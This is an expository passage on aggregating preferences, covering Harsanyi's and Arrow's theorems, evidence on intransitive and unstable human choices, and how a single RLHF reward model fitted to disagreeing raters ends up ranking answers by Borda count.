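The third premise is a version of the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. From these premises it follows that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here *u* is person *i*'s utility for the outcome, derived from that person's choices between gambles, and *w* is a positive weight. *W* represents the overall ranking, so a gamble with a higher average *W* is better overall.

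A small example shows where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann and Ben may each receive a prize, which has a utility of 1 to whoever gets it, while getting nothing has a utility of 0. One coin toss gives a prize to Ann on heads and to Ben on tails. Another gives prizes to both on heads and to neither on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance of a prize either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By the third premise, the tosses are equally good overall. By the second, a toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so

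$$W(\text{Ann only}) + W(\text{Ben only}) = W(\text{both}) + W(\text{neither})$$

If we set the value of neither Ann nor Ben getting a prize to 0, the value of both getting one is the value of only Ann getting one plus the value of only Ben getting one.

Someone who values equality for its own sake may resist the conclusion by rejecting the third premise. In the same example, the first toss always gives a prize to only one person, while the second always gives both the same outcome. Such a person may think the second toss is better even though neither Ann nor Ben does.

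The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. If giving a single prize to Ann would be as good overall as giving it to Ben, the premise implies that tossing a coin between them would be no better than handing it to Ann, although the toss seems fairer. A defender could treat "Ann wins after a fair toss" and "Ann is handed the prize" as different outcomes, but that would make the axioms harder to test, as counting regret did in Allais's example.

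### The weights and the meaning of utility

Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism even if all its premises are true. One problem is that it doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights on Ann's and Ben's original scores favour y, but giving Ben a weight of 0.01 favours x, and both rankings satisfy the premises. Requiring equal weights would not settle the ranking by itself, because we could still divide Ben's scores by 100 before applying the weights. The theorem shows that an overall ranking of this kind must involve some exchange rate between Ann and Ben, but that rate must come from outside the theorem.

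Greaves accepts this criticism but disputes another, that *u* may not measure well-being. Suppose well-being comes in definite amounts, and Ann and Ben are both cautious, so each one's utility is the square root of their well-being. Each would choose a guaranteed 25 units of well-being over a coin toss between 0 and 81, because the guaranteed 25 has a utility of 5 and the toss has an average utility of 4.5. Now suppose one policy gives each of them 25 units, and another gives one of them 81 and the other nothing. The equal policy produces more total utility, 10 to 9, but the unequal policy produces more total well-being, 81 to 50. Classical utilitarians meant to add well-being, so they would choose the unequal policy, which Harsanyi's formula rejects if it gives the two people equal weights.

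Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning. People could say that one life was better than another, but it was indeterminate whether the difference between two lives was, say, twice the difference between two others. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to use gambles to make the term precise, and she calls the objection a "semantic storm in a teacup".

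Her reply works if nothing else determines the sizes of differences in well-being, but it won't satisfy someone who believes, as Sidgwick and Edgeworth did, that pleasures have amounts that don't depend on the risks people take to get them. Sen also thought introspection could give such amounts meaning. Greaves may be right that this dispute is about words, but the dispute about weights is substantive because different weights lead to different choices of plan.

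### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's premises involve gambles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow examined what can be done with much less information, asking how a group could rank its options using only each member's ranking. He wanted a rule that meets these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
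- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where they place other options.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of his conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two.

Majority voting can violate the first condition. Suppose one voter ranks a library above a pool above a park, a second ranks the pool above the park above the library, and a third ranks the park above the library above the pool. Two of the three then prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the park, and two prefer the park to the library.

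The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it, violates the third condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, fifteen people rank four options, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves x from second place to first and z from third to fourth. That voter still prefers x to z, and nobody else changes their ranking, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

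Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still applies when the rankings are replaced with utilities on an interval scale, if nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. Suppose Ben scores x at 0 and y at 10. By moving his zero and changing his unit, we can turn these into any other two numbers, as long as y stays higher. A rule that looks only at his scores for x and y, and isn't affected by such changes, can therefore use only the fact that he prefers y, which is the same information his ranking gave.

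Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if we can compare welfare between people. If we can compare how well off people are, the group can rank outcomes by the position of the worst-off person. If we can compare their gains and losses, it can rank outcomes by total welfare. Both rules meet the rest of Arrow's conditions. Blackorby and Bossert call richer information of this kind the most promising way out of the theorem. A group could also avoid the impossibility by letting other options affect its ranking of x and y, as the Borda count does. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) grants that social choice does not strictly require interpersonal comparisons, but defends a broader version of the claim that it does.

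Arrow's theorem is therefore a weaker objection to a single score for a population than it may seem. It shows that people's rankings alone do not contain enough information to construct a score that meets his conditions. If different people's values can also be compared, several rules can combine them into a score, and choosing between those rules is partly a moral decision.

### The separateness of persons

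In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache. Utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, so it can justify Ann's pain by a larger benefit to Ben. But Ann gets nothing in return, and no single person experiences both the pain and the benefit.

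A utilitarian can agree that Ann and Ben are separate people and that Ben's gain doesn't compensate Ann. Adding their scores assumes only that each person's interests matter and that the interests of more people can matter more. Refusing to add also has unattractive results. If a doctor can spare either one patient a severe pain or a thousand patients a slightly milder one, the thousand seem to have the stronger claim.

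Harsanyi also replied that a moral judgement is one a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Suppose one arrangement gives 99 people a utility of 80 and one person 10, and another gives everybody 50. The average is 79.3 in the first and 50 in the second, so the person should choose the first. Because these utilities come from choices between gambles, they already take caution about risk into account.

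Rawls used a similar thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their place in it. He argued that they should not gamble with their whole lives, and should judge economic inequalities by how the worst-off group fares. This standard favours 50 for everyone in the example.

Harsanyi's reasoning is sound for someone who actually faces that gamble, but the person left with 10 never took it and can ask why a hypothetical choice should bind them. In a Japanese article on Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism, Ikeda (2010) reads Rawls as making this kind of objection, which is more about how utilitarians justify policies than about which policies they support. Ikeda writes that utilitarianism treats people as containers for good experiences, while ordinary morality gives each person a right to reasons they could accept from their own point of view.

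### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose each loaf of bread gives the monster 100 points and anyone else 1, however many loaves the monster has already eaten. The total is then highest if the monster gets all the bread.

One can reply that no such creature exists. Even people who love bread get less from the tenth loaf than from the first, so in practice the sum usually favours sharing. But Sen describes a more realistic case that reverses the example. If a disability makes Ben consistently worse at turning income into enjoyment, maximising the sum adds to his disadvantage by giving him less income, as in Edgeworth's division of resources between people of unequal capacity.

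Disabled people often gain more from extra money, for example if it pays for a wheelchair, and the utilitarian sum would then favour Ben. But Sen's objection concerns someone who gains less from every extra pound, so these cases don't answer it.

### The sum or the worst off

People who find these results unacceptable can keep the scores and change the rule that combines them. Suppose Ann's and Ben's scores are fully comparable, with a meaningful zero, and the town has three plans.

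| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Worst off | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 100 | 4 | **104** | 4 | 12 |
| Plan Q | 49 | 36 | 85 | 36 | **13** |
| Plan R | 40 | 38 | 78 | **38** | 12.5 |

The sum selects P, which leaves Ben with almost nothing. Maximin, which ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person is, selects R. The last column is an example of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it selects Q. Raising someone from 4 to 9 adds as much to this column's total as raising someone from 81 to 100.

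Maximin ranks R above Q because Ben gains 2 points, although Ann loses 9. Awkwardly, it would still rank R higher if a million other people each lost 9 as well. Prioritarianism avoids both extremes, but someone has to decide how quickly the value of a benefit should fall as people become better off, and the square root is only one possibility.

The rules also depend on the scale in different ways. If we add 50 to all of Ben's scores, the sum still selects P, but maximin and the sum of square roots now select P too. Maximin changes because Ann has become the worst-off person under Q and R.

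All three rules use the same scores, so more data about Ann and Ben would not show which rule is right. A developer makes a moral choice whether they train a model to serve its worst-off group or to maximise the average.

### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

A common shortcut is to normalise everyone's scores to the same scale. The simplest version gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. This prevents anyone from dominating the total by reporting enormous numbers, and it doesn't require comparing people's feelings.

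If each person's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adding them up when there are only two options amounts to a majority vote, because everyone gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Suppose a clinic has one painkiller left, and Ann has a slight headache while Ben has a broken leg. Each wants the pill, so giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben both score 1. The scale favours Ann because it counts her preference as much as Ben's, although she has less at stake.

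It can also penalise people who have something to fear. Plans x and y tie on this scale, although Ben originally preferred y by 10 points and Ann preferred x by only 1. Suppose someone then proposes plan z, which would demolish Ben's house. Ben rates z 90 points below x, while Ann rates it equal to y. Ben's scores now cover 100 points, so the gap between x and y shrinks to a tenth of his scale.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
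|---|---|---|---|
| Plan x | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Plan y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan x now wins easily because of a proposal that has no chance of success, which breaks Arrow's third condition. The town could avoid this by measuring everyone against a fixed set of possible lives, but it would have to decide which lives to include.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two further problems with tying people's welfare to their most and least preferred options. One is expensive tastes. A man who cares about little except vintage champagne scores close to 0 without it, so helping the worst off may mean buying him champagne with public money. The other is adaptation. A poor widow who has learned to want very little may score close to 1.

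Normalisation is easier to defend as a way of giving people equal influence, as in an election, than as a measure of how much they gain. Other scales also favour some people. Adding raw ratings favours those who use large numbers, and adding separately fitted Bradley–Terry scores favours those who choose consistently.

### Whose preferences, what scale and what rule

Representing a population's preferences with a single score requires deciding whose preferences count, how to put them on a common scale and what rule to use to combine them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting a reward model to people who disagree both estimates and combines their preferences, which fixes trade-offs between their values without making the method explicit.

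Deciding whose preferences to count can matter as much as deciding how to add them. Sen points out that voting leaves out the preferences of anyone who doesn't vote, and that a judgement about social welfare should not ignore less assertive people. Comparison data similarly come from a small group of annotators, while the system trained on them may serve millions of people who were never asked.

Even the choice between x and y depends on all three decisions. Plan x wins if nobody asks Ben, y wins if Ann's and Ben's original points count equally, and the plans tie if each person's scores run from 0 to 1. A rule that helps the worst off could select either plan, depending on whether Ann or Ben starts out worse off.

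## Whether people's comparisons fit one scale

Ann and Ben each had a consistent set of scores. Real people supply only choices, and whether any scores fit those choices is an empirical question. One person might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose differently from day to day. Different people's choices might also conflict so much that a single scale fits none of them. Psychologists have studied individual choices closely since the 1960s, mostly with small gambles. AI developers have gathered far more comparisons but have seldom asked the same person the same question twice.

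### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce circular preferences on purpose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each gamble offers a slightly better chance of winning than the one above it and a slightly smaller prize. The cards gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours on the list and the better chance when they were far apart. Such a person would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

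Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their choices. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of those six cycles statistically significant.

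Afterwards, one participant described his method almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a shorter test with 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern on the original set. Only 6 did when the gambles differed by larger steps in the chance of winning, and 8 did when they differed by smaller steps in the prize. Tversky asked whether reliable cycles can occur and did not claim to measure how common they are.

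### Circular preferences or changing ones

The options a person chooses most often in paired comparisons can form a cycle even if she never held a circular preference. Three voters with consistent rankings of a library, a pool and a park can produce a majority cycle, and so can one person who holds each of those rankings on a third of her days. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who always meets a student at the place nearest her last class. Over a week her choices seem to form a cycle, although she applies the same sensible rule every time.

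They tested whether rankings that change but are always transitive could explain Tversky's data. Suppose someone chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. Her ranking must then put x above y and y above z at least 80% of the time, so she must choose x over z at least that often. In general,

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1$$

This condition is much looser than the Bradley–Terry model, in which the first two rates determine the third exactly. The three answers with rates of 73%, 73% and 60% satisfy the condition, since 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.86, even though no spacing of points could reproduce those rates. A poor Bradley–Terry fit is therefore not evidence of circular preferences. The cycle in which each answer beats the next 73% of the time breaks the condition, because 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27 = 1.19.

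Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, so the first two rates minus the third come to 1.15. But 20 choices per pair is a small sample. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone whose rankings were always transitive could exceed the limit by at least this much about a third of the time. Six of the eight participants fell outside the limits, but only one did so clearly, and another was borderline.

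Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set with equal average payoffs, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student broke the limits significantly on both cash sets, and nobody else did on any set. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used the same test on people with damage to a region at the front of the brain and found that preferences can be unstable without being circular.

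The test has two weaknesses. First, it treats each choice as a separate draw from a person's possible rankings. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with a different approach. If people keep one ranking for a whole session and then switch, their 20 choices are not separate draws. Second, the test detected 77% of violations in simulations, but those violations were chosen at random and many were presumably large. Small violations would be harder to detect.

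Failing to reject transitivity is also different from finding evidence for it. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared a model in which a person's rankings are transitive but can change from moment to moment with a model that has no restrictions. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. The evidence was strongly against the transitive model for three of Tversky's eight participants, including the first, whose choices the unrestricted model predicted about ten times as well. It strongly favoured the transitive model for two participants and was indecisive for the other three. In later experiments with the same kind of gambles, the evidence was strongly against transitive rankings for about a quarter of participants.

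Researchers also disagree about whether Tversky's original result has been replicated. *Risky decision making* lists the 2011 experiment among several that failed to reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard and his co-authors had earlier found that a circular model fitted the choices of four people in that experiment well. A group as a whole can fail to show the pattern even if some individuals in it do.

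Most people's choices among these gambles seem compatible with transitive preferences that vary, while a minority probably do have cyclic preferences when the options are designed to encourage them. Ranyard and colleagues found that weighing the difference in chance against the difference in prize best explained the choices of five of the six participants with majority cycles. Those people were comparing the options attribute by attribute, so how good a gamble seemed depended on which gamble it was compared with, and a score given to each gamble on its own cannot reproduce that.

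A scalar reward may fail even on the more favourable reading, in which someone's ranking is transitive each day but changes between days. A reward model that does not know which ranking the person holds today, for example because it does not know where the professor has been teaching, may have to fit choice rates that no scores can match.

People's choices between AI answers might also form cycles, but showing this would take separate evidence. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but offer no data. AI answers differ in several respects, such as accuracy and warmth, and a rater might ignore small differences in one of them, as Tversky's students ignored small differences in the chance of winning. Testing this would require raters to judge the same pairs many times.

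### Differences between people and countries

Early RLHF projects measured how often raters agreed with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time in 2022, and rates across several projects ranged from 63% to 77%. These figures are dated but remain the usual reference point. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time, so the raters' agreement was roughly a quarter to a half of the way from chance to complete agreement.

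An agreement rate doesn't show who disagrees with whom, but newer datasets link each rating to a person. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published one of the best known, PRISM, in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and surveyed them about themselves and their values. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Which models scored best depended on whose ratings the researchers used. But the participants chose their topics, within broad instructions, so people in different countries seldom scored the same text. Some of the apparent differences between groups may come from the questions they asked.

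Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Answers that are too similar can hide disagreement in any dataset of comparisons. If both answers to a question about marriage take a secular view, a religious rater and a secular one may pick the same answer for its clearer prose, and the data will record agreement. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately varied answers and used them to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons from raters in the five countries.

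These studies support the claim that populations differ in which answers they prefer, and suggest that earlier datasets understated the differences. They are weaker evidence about any individual. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a national average can hide much disagreement within the country. Dividing people into finer groups, for example by age, sex and religion together, reveals more of that disagreement but makes the estimates less certain because each group has fewer people.

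### Asking the same person twice

When 73% of choices favour one answer, each person may be wavering and choose it 73% of the time, or 73% of people may always choose it while the rest always choose the other. In both cases, two raters chosen at random agree with a probability of 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, so the agreement rate can't show which is true. Asking the same people again can, because people who waver repeat their own answer only 61% of the time, while people with fixed preferences always do.

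*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about their users, includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| | Who is compared | Agreement |
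|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Different raters | 73% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), originally "much better" | The same rater after three days | 73.9% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), originally "slightly better" | The same rater after three days | 58.6% |

Even when their preferences were strong, these people repeated their own choices only about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and only ten people took part. The newer figures are also lower because they count a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice. Still, the figures suggest that a good part of the disagreement between raters may come from people who would not repeat their own answers.

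Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the existing PRISM data and found 683 cases in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI system greeted them and offered help.

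That looks like pure noise, but the greeting's score may have depended partly on the answers shown with it. PRISM's participants saw the first answers in each conversation side by side, so the greeting may have appeared next to better answers on one occasion and worse ones on another.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own repeats, although the overall rate was 20%. Both figures can be right if the raters with the most repeats were much more consistent than the rest, or if the 56% excludes raters who were never inconsistent.

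In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In the 281 cases where one person rated both versions, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

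The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ordinary noise would tend to cancel out in an average, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that unstable answers bias the results. The gap could partly reflect the limits of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent raters could then also remove people who really are more permissive, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

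### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues (2024), sorts disagreements between raters into ten causes, grouped under unclear tasks, style, refusals and rater mistakes. Most disagreements had causes other than mistakes. One rater may want a short answer and another a thorough one, or they may read a vague request differently. Disagreement over whether an AI system should have refused a request comes closest to a difference in moral views.

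Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases in PRISM in which people disagreed with themselves, giving an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They thought the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four cases to careless or confused rating and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

These proportions describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they do not show that most ratings reflect no preference. The sorting also relied on content. An unstable score for a greeting counted as having no preference because a greeting gives people little to prefer, so it is unsurprising that every unstable score for generic content ended up in that group.

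In one of the 14 cases, the user asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, the AI system gave a neutral answer, and the same person scored it 87 once and 54 another time. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the rater was thinking of a different standard each time. If so, a reward model would need information about which standard the rater was using.

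Repeating a question will not reveal every cause of disagreement. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. The data would look like a lasting difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove it. Repetition also cannot separate taste from morality, since a person may be equally consistent in preferring short answers and in objecting to a joke about religion. To tell these apart, a developer would have to ask raters for their reasons. The distinction matters because giving each person the length of answer they like is much less contentious than giving each person the moral views they like.

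Carelessness is the easiest cause of inconsistency to reduce, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that some people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures also explained little about who was inconsistent, so developers cannot easily screen these people out in advance.

### What a forced choice hides

Forcing someone to choose when she has no preference can make her choices cyclic. Suppose Maria is indifferent between three gambles and chooses between each pair an odd number of times, in effect by tossing a coin. Her majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely results are cycles. With five gambles, they will contain at least one cycle 88% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues consider indifference plausible for some of Tversky's pairs and recommend letting people express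 it. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober let people do so in another experiment, and transitive rankings that allow ties could account for the choices.

Surveys of public opinion have a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. They also cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave largely unrelated answers. An AI system's answer gives raters something more concrete to judge than an abstract political question does, but they increasingly have to judge whether an answer is fair or appropriate, which is less concrete.

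Asking how strong a preference is also adds information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. A Bradley–Terry scale measures how reliable a preference is, and this result suggests that reliability at least partly tracks strength, although a sample of ten people is too small to show how closely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" comparisons because the others were so unstable. This made the data cleaner but left out close decisions, including any in which a rater saw strong reasons on both sides.

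Comparisons of pairs can fail to show how people disagree, even if everyone is perfectly consistent. For example, half the people in one town might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second town half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Anonymous comparisons cannot tell the towns apart because every pair splits evenly in both, even though B is the last choice of half the people in the second town and of nobody in the first. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that comparisons of pairs cannot identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. In this example, having each person compare all three pairs and recording who made each choice would also be enough.

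Scores avoid forcing a choice, but they can conflict with the choices people make. In experiments from 1971 that Ghafouri and colleagues mention, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose one option over another yet give the second a higher value when asked for a number. A developer can therefore get different rankings from the same people depending on whether they collect ratings or choices.

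### Whether comparisons can reveal differences in kind

Comparisons could in principle show that two goods differ in kind, but most existing datasets were not designed to. To find out whether Maria gives company strict priority over chocolate, someone would have to keep offering her more chocolate and see whether she ever chose it over company. Datasets of AI answers record which of two answers a person preferred, but they seldom vary one quality step by step while holding the other fixed. A person who consistently chooses accurate answers over friendly ones might therefore give accuracy strict priority, or might accept slightly less of it for a large enough gain in friendliness.

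Options that cannot be ranked are also hard to detect. If people split evenly between law and music, and between better-paid law and music, but choose better-paid law over law 95% of the time, the rates satisfy Regenwetter and colleagues' condition, since 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.95 = 0.05. Someone who can rank all three options, but whose ranking changes from day to day, could produce the same rates. Adding an "about the same" option does not resolve the ambiguity, because people may choose it when two answers are equally good or when they do not know how to compare them. Equal scores in PRISM are ambiguous in the same way.

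The evidence does support the view that people judge by several considerations and do not always give them the same weight. Tversky's students switched between judging by the prize and judging by the chance of winning it, and the PRISM rater may have switched between fairness and frankness. Bentham and Mill could both accept this. A better test would ask a rater to compare a friendly answer containing one factual mistake with a cold answer containing none, then vary the number of mistakes and the degree of friendliness. The rater could reply "equally good" or "cannot compare" as well as choose one. The test would also need to repeat the same questions with the same person some days later, because a refusal to compare that disappears within days is poor evidence that friendliness and accuracy have no common scale.

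## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and they seldom know why people disagree about which of two answers is better. Fitting the model resolves these disagreements in some way, even though nobody designed it to do that.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users, who come from richer families, would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That is slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college. Income is hidden context because it affects the comparisons,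 but the reward model receives only a request and a response.

Hidden context can also include the date, random mistakes and the instructions the rater was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic to test the effect of instructions. In half of the dataset's comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then used the models to score pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get a harmful answer out of an AI system.

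| Comparisons used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time. Its training data did not include which question each rater was answering, so a harmful answer could get a high score for being helpful.

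### Why the scores follow average win rates

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly spread comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, or average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this still holds when the comparisons come from people who disagree, or depend on any other hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that each option can have its own score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind the proof appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

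The proof starts from a fact about the best fit, that the scores predict as many wins for each option as people actually gave it. Write *r* for the fitted scores and σ for the logistic function. If we count every option as winning half the time against itself, then for each option *a*

$$\sum_c \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_c P(a \succ c)$$

where *c* runs over all the options. The right-hand side is *a*'s Borda count multiplied by the number of options. The left-hand side depends on *a* only through its score, and it rises as that score rises, because each term does. So if *a* has a higher Borda count than *b*, it must also have a higher score.

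Suppose users ask an assistant how to spend Saturday, and 60% of them prefer a hike to a museum. With only these two options, the hike's fitted reward is 0.41 higher than the museum's. Now suppose there is a third option, visiting the same museum at a slightly busier time, which everyone likes a little less. Then 60% of people rank the options hike, quiet museum, busy museum, and 40% rank them quiet museum, busy museum, hike. The hike wins 60% of its comparisons, the quiet museum 70% and the busy museum 20%. The quiet museum's fitted reward is now about 0.3 higher than the hike's.

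| Comparison | What people choose | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hike over quiet museum | 60% | 42% |
| Hike over busy museum | 60% | 78% |
| Quiet museum over busy museum | 100% | 82% |

Nobody's opinion of the hike has changed, but the quiet museum gained because it wins every comparison with its near-duplicate. This matters for language models, which can easily produce many versions of one answer that differ only in wording. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, who give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Their method keeps the scores stable when someone adds a near-duplicate, but a developer first has to decide how to measure the similarity between two answers.

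The result also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the hikers claimed to prefer the busy museum to the quiet one, the quiet museum's win rate would fall to 40% and the busy museum's would rise to 50%. The hike would then come first, still at 60%. Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of tactic.

Even when most people prefer the better option, the fitted reward model may not rank it first. Suppose the hikers value the hike at 10, the quiet museum at 1 and the busy one at 0.9, while the others value them at 0, 2 and 1.9. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 1.3. In every pair, most people prefer the option with the higher average, yet the model still ranks the quiet museum first.

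Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count as an average over people. For each person, it uses the share of the other options they rank below a given option, instead of their utility for that option. The hike scores 1 for the hikers and 0 for everyone else, whether the hikers love it or only slightly prefer it. The quiet museum scores 0.5 for the hikers and 1 for everyone else. A strong preference therefore has no more influence than a weak one that produces the same ranking.

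### The grant in numbers

The college example has only two options, so near-duplicates play no part in it. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point if the chatbot shows them information about the grant, because it takes up space. The other 20% gain 10 points. These figures are only an illustration. Showing the information then changes the average user's utility by

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

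If everyone picks the option that is better for them, hiding the information wins 80% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap in favour of hiding it is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A chatbot trained on that reward would hide the information from everyone.

If low-income users instead gain only 2 points, the average change is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so hiding the information is better on average. But the comparisons are still 80% for hiding it and 20% for showing it.

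No method that uses only these comparisons can be right in both cases, because it produces the same output in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed method of turning pooled comparisons into scores will rank the average utilities of some population wrongly, even with unlimited data. The problem is therefore not specific to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Asking people for numerical ratings would avoid this problem. If users rated the information −1 or 10, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average of 1.2. But that average is meaningful only if a point is worth the same for every user, and the repeated scores in PRISM showed that people's ratings have other problems. Ratings would also give strong preferences more influence, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

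Pooled comparisons can also make conflict look like indifference. Suppose half of users love jokes in an assistant's answers and half hate them, while in another population nobody cares and people choose at random. In both populations, answers with jokes win 50% of the time, so the reward model gives answers with and without jokes the same score. Equal scores may be right on average if the two camps feel equally strongly. But asking each user whether they want jokes would be worthwhile only in the divided population.

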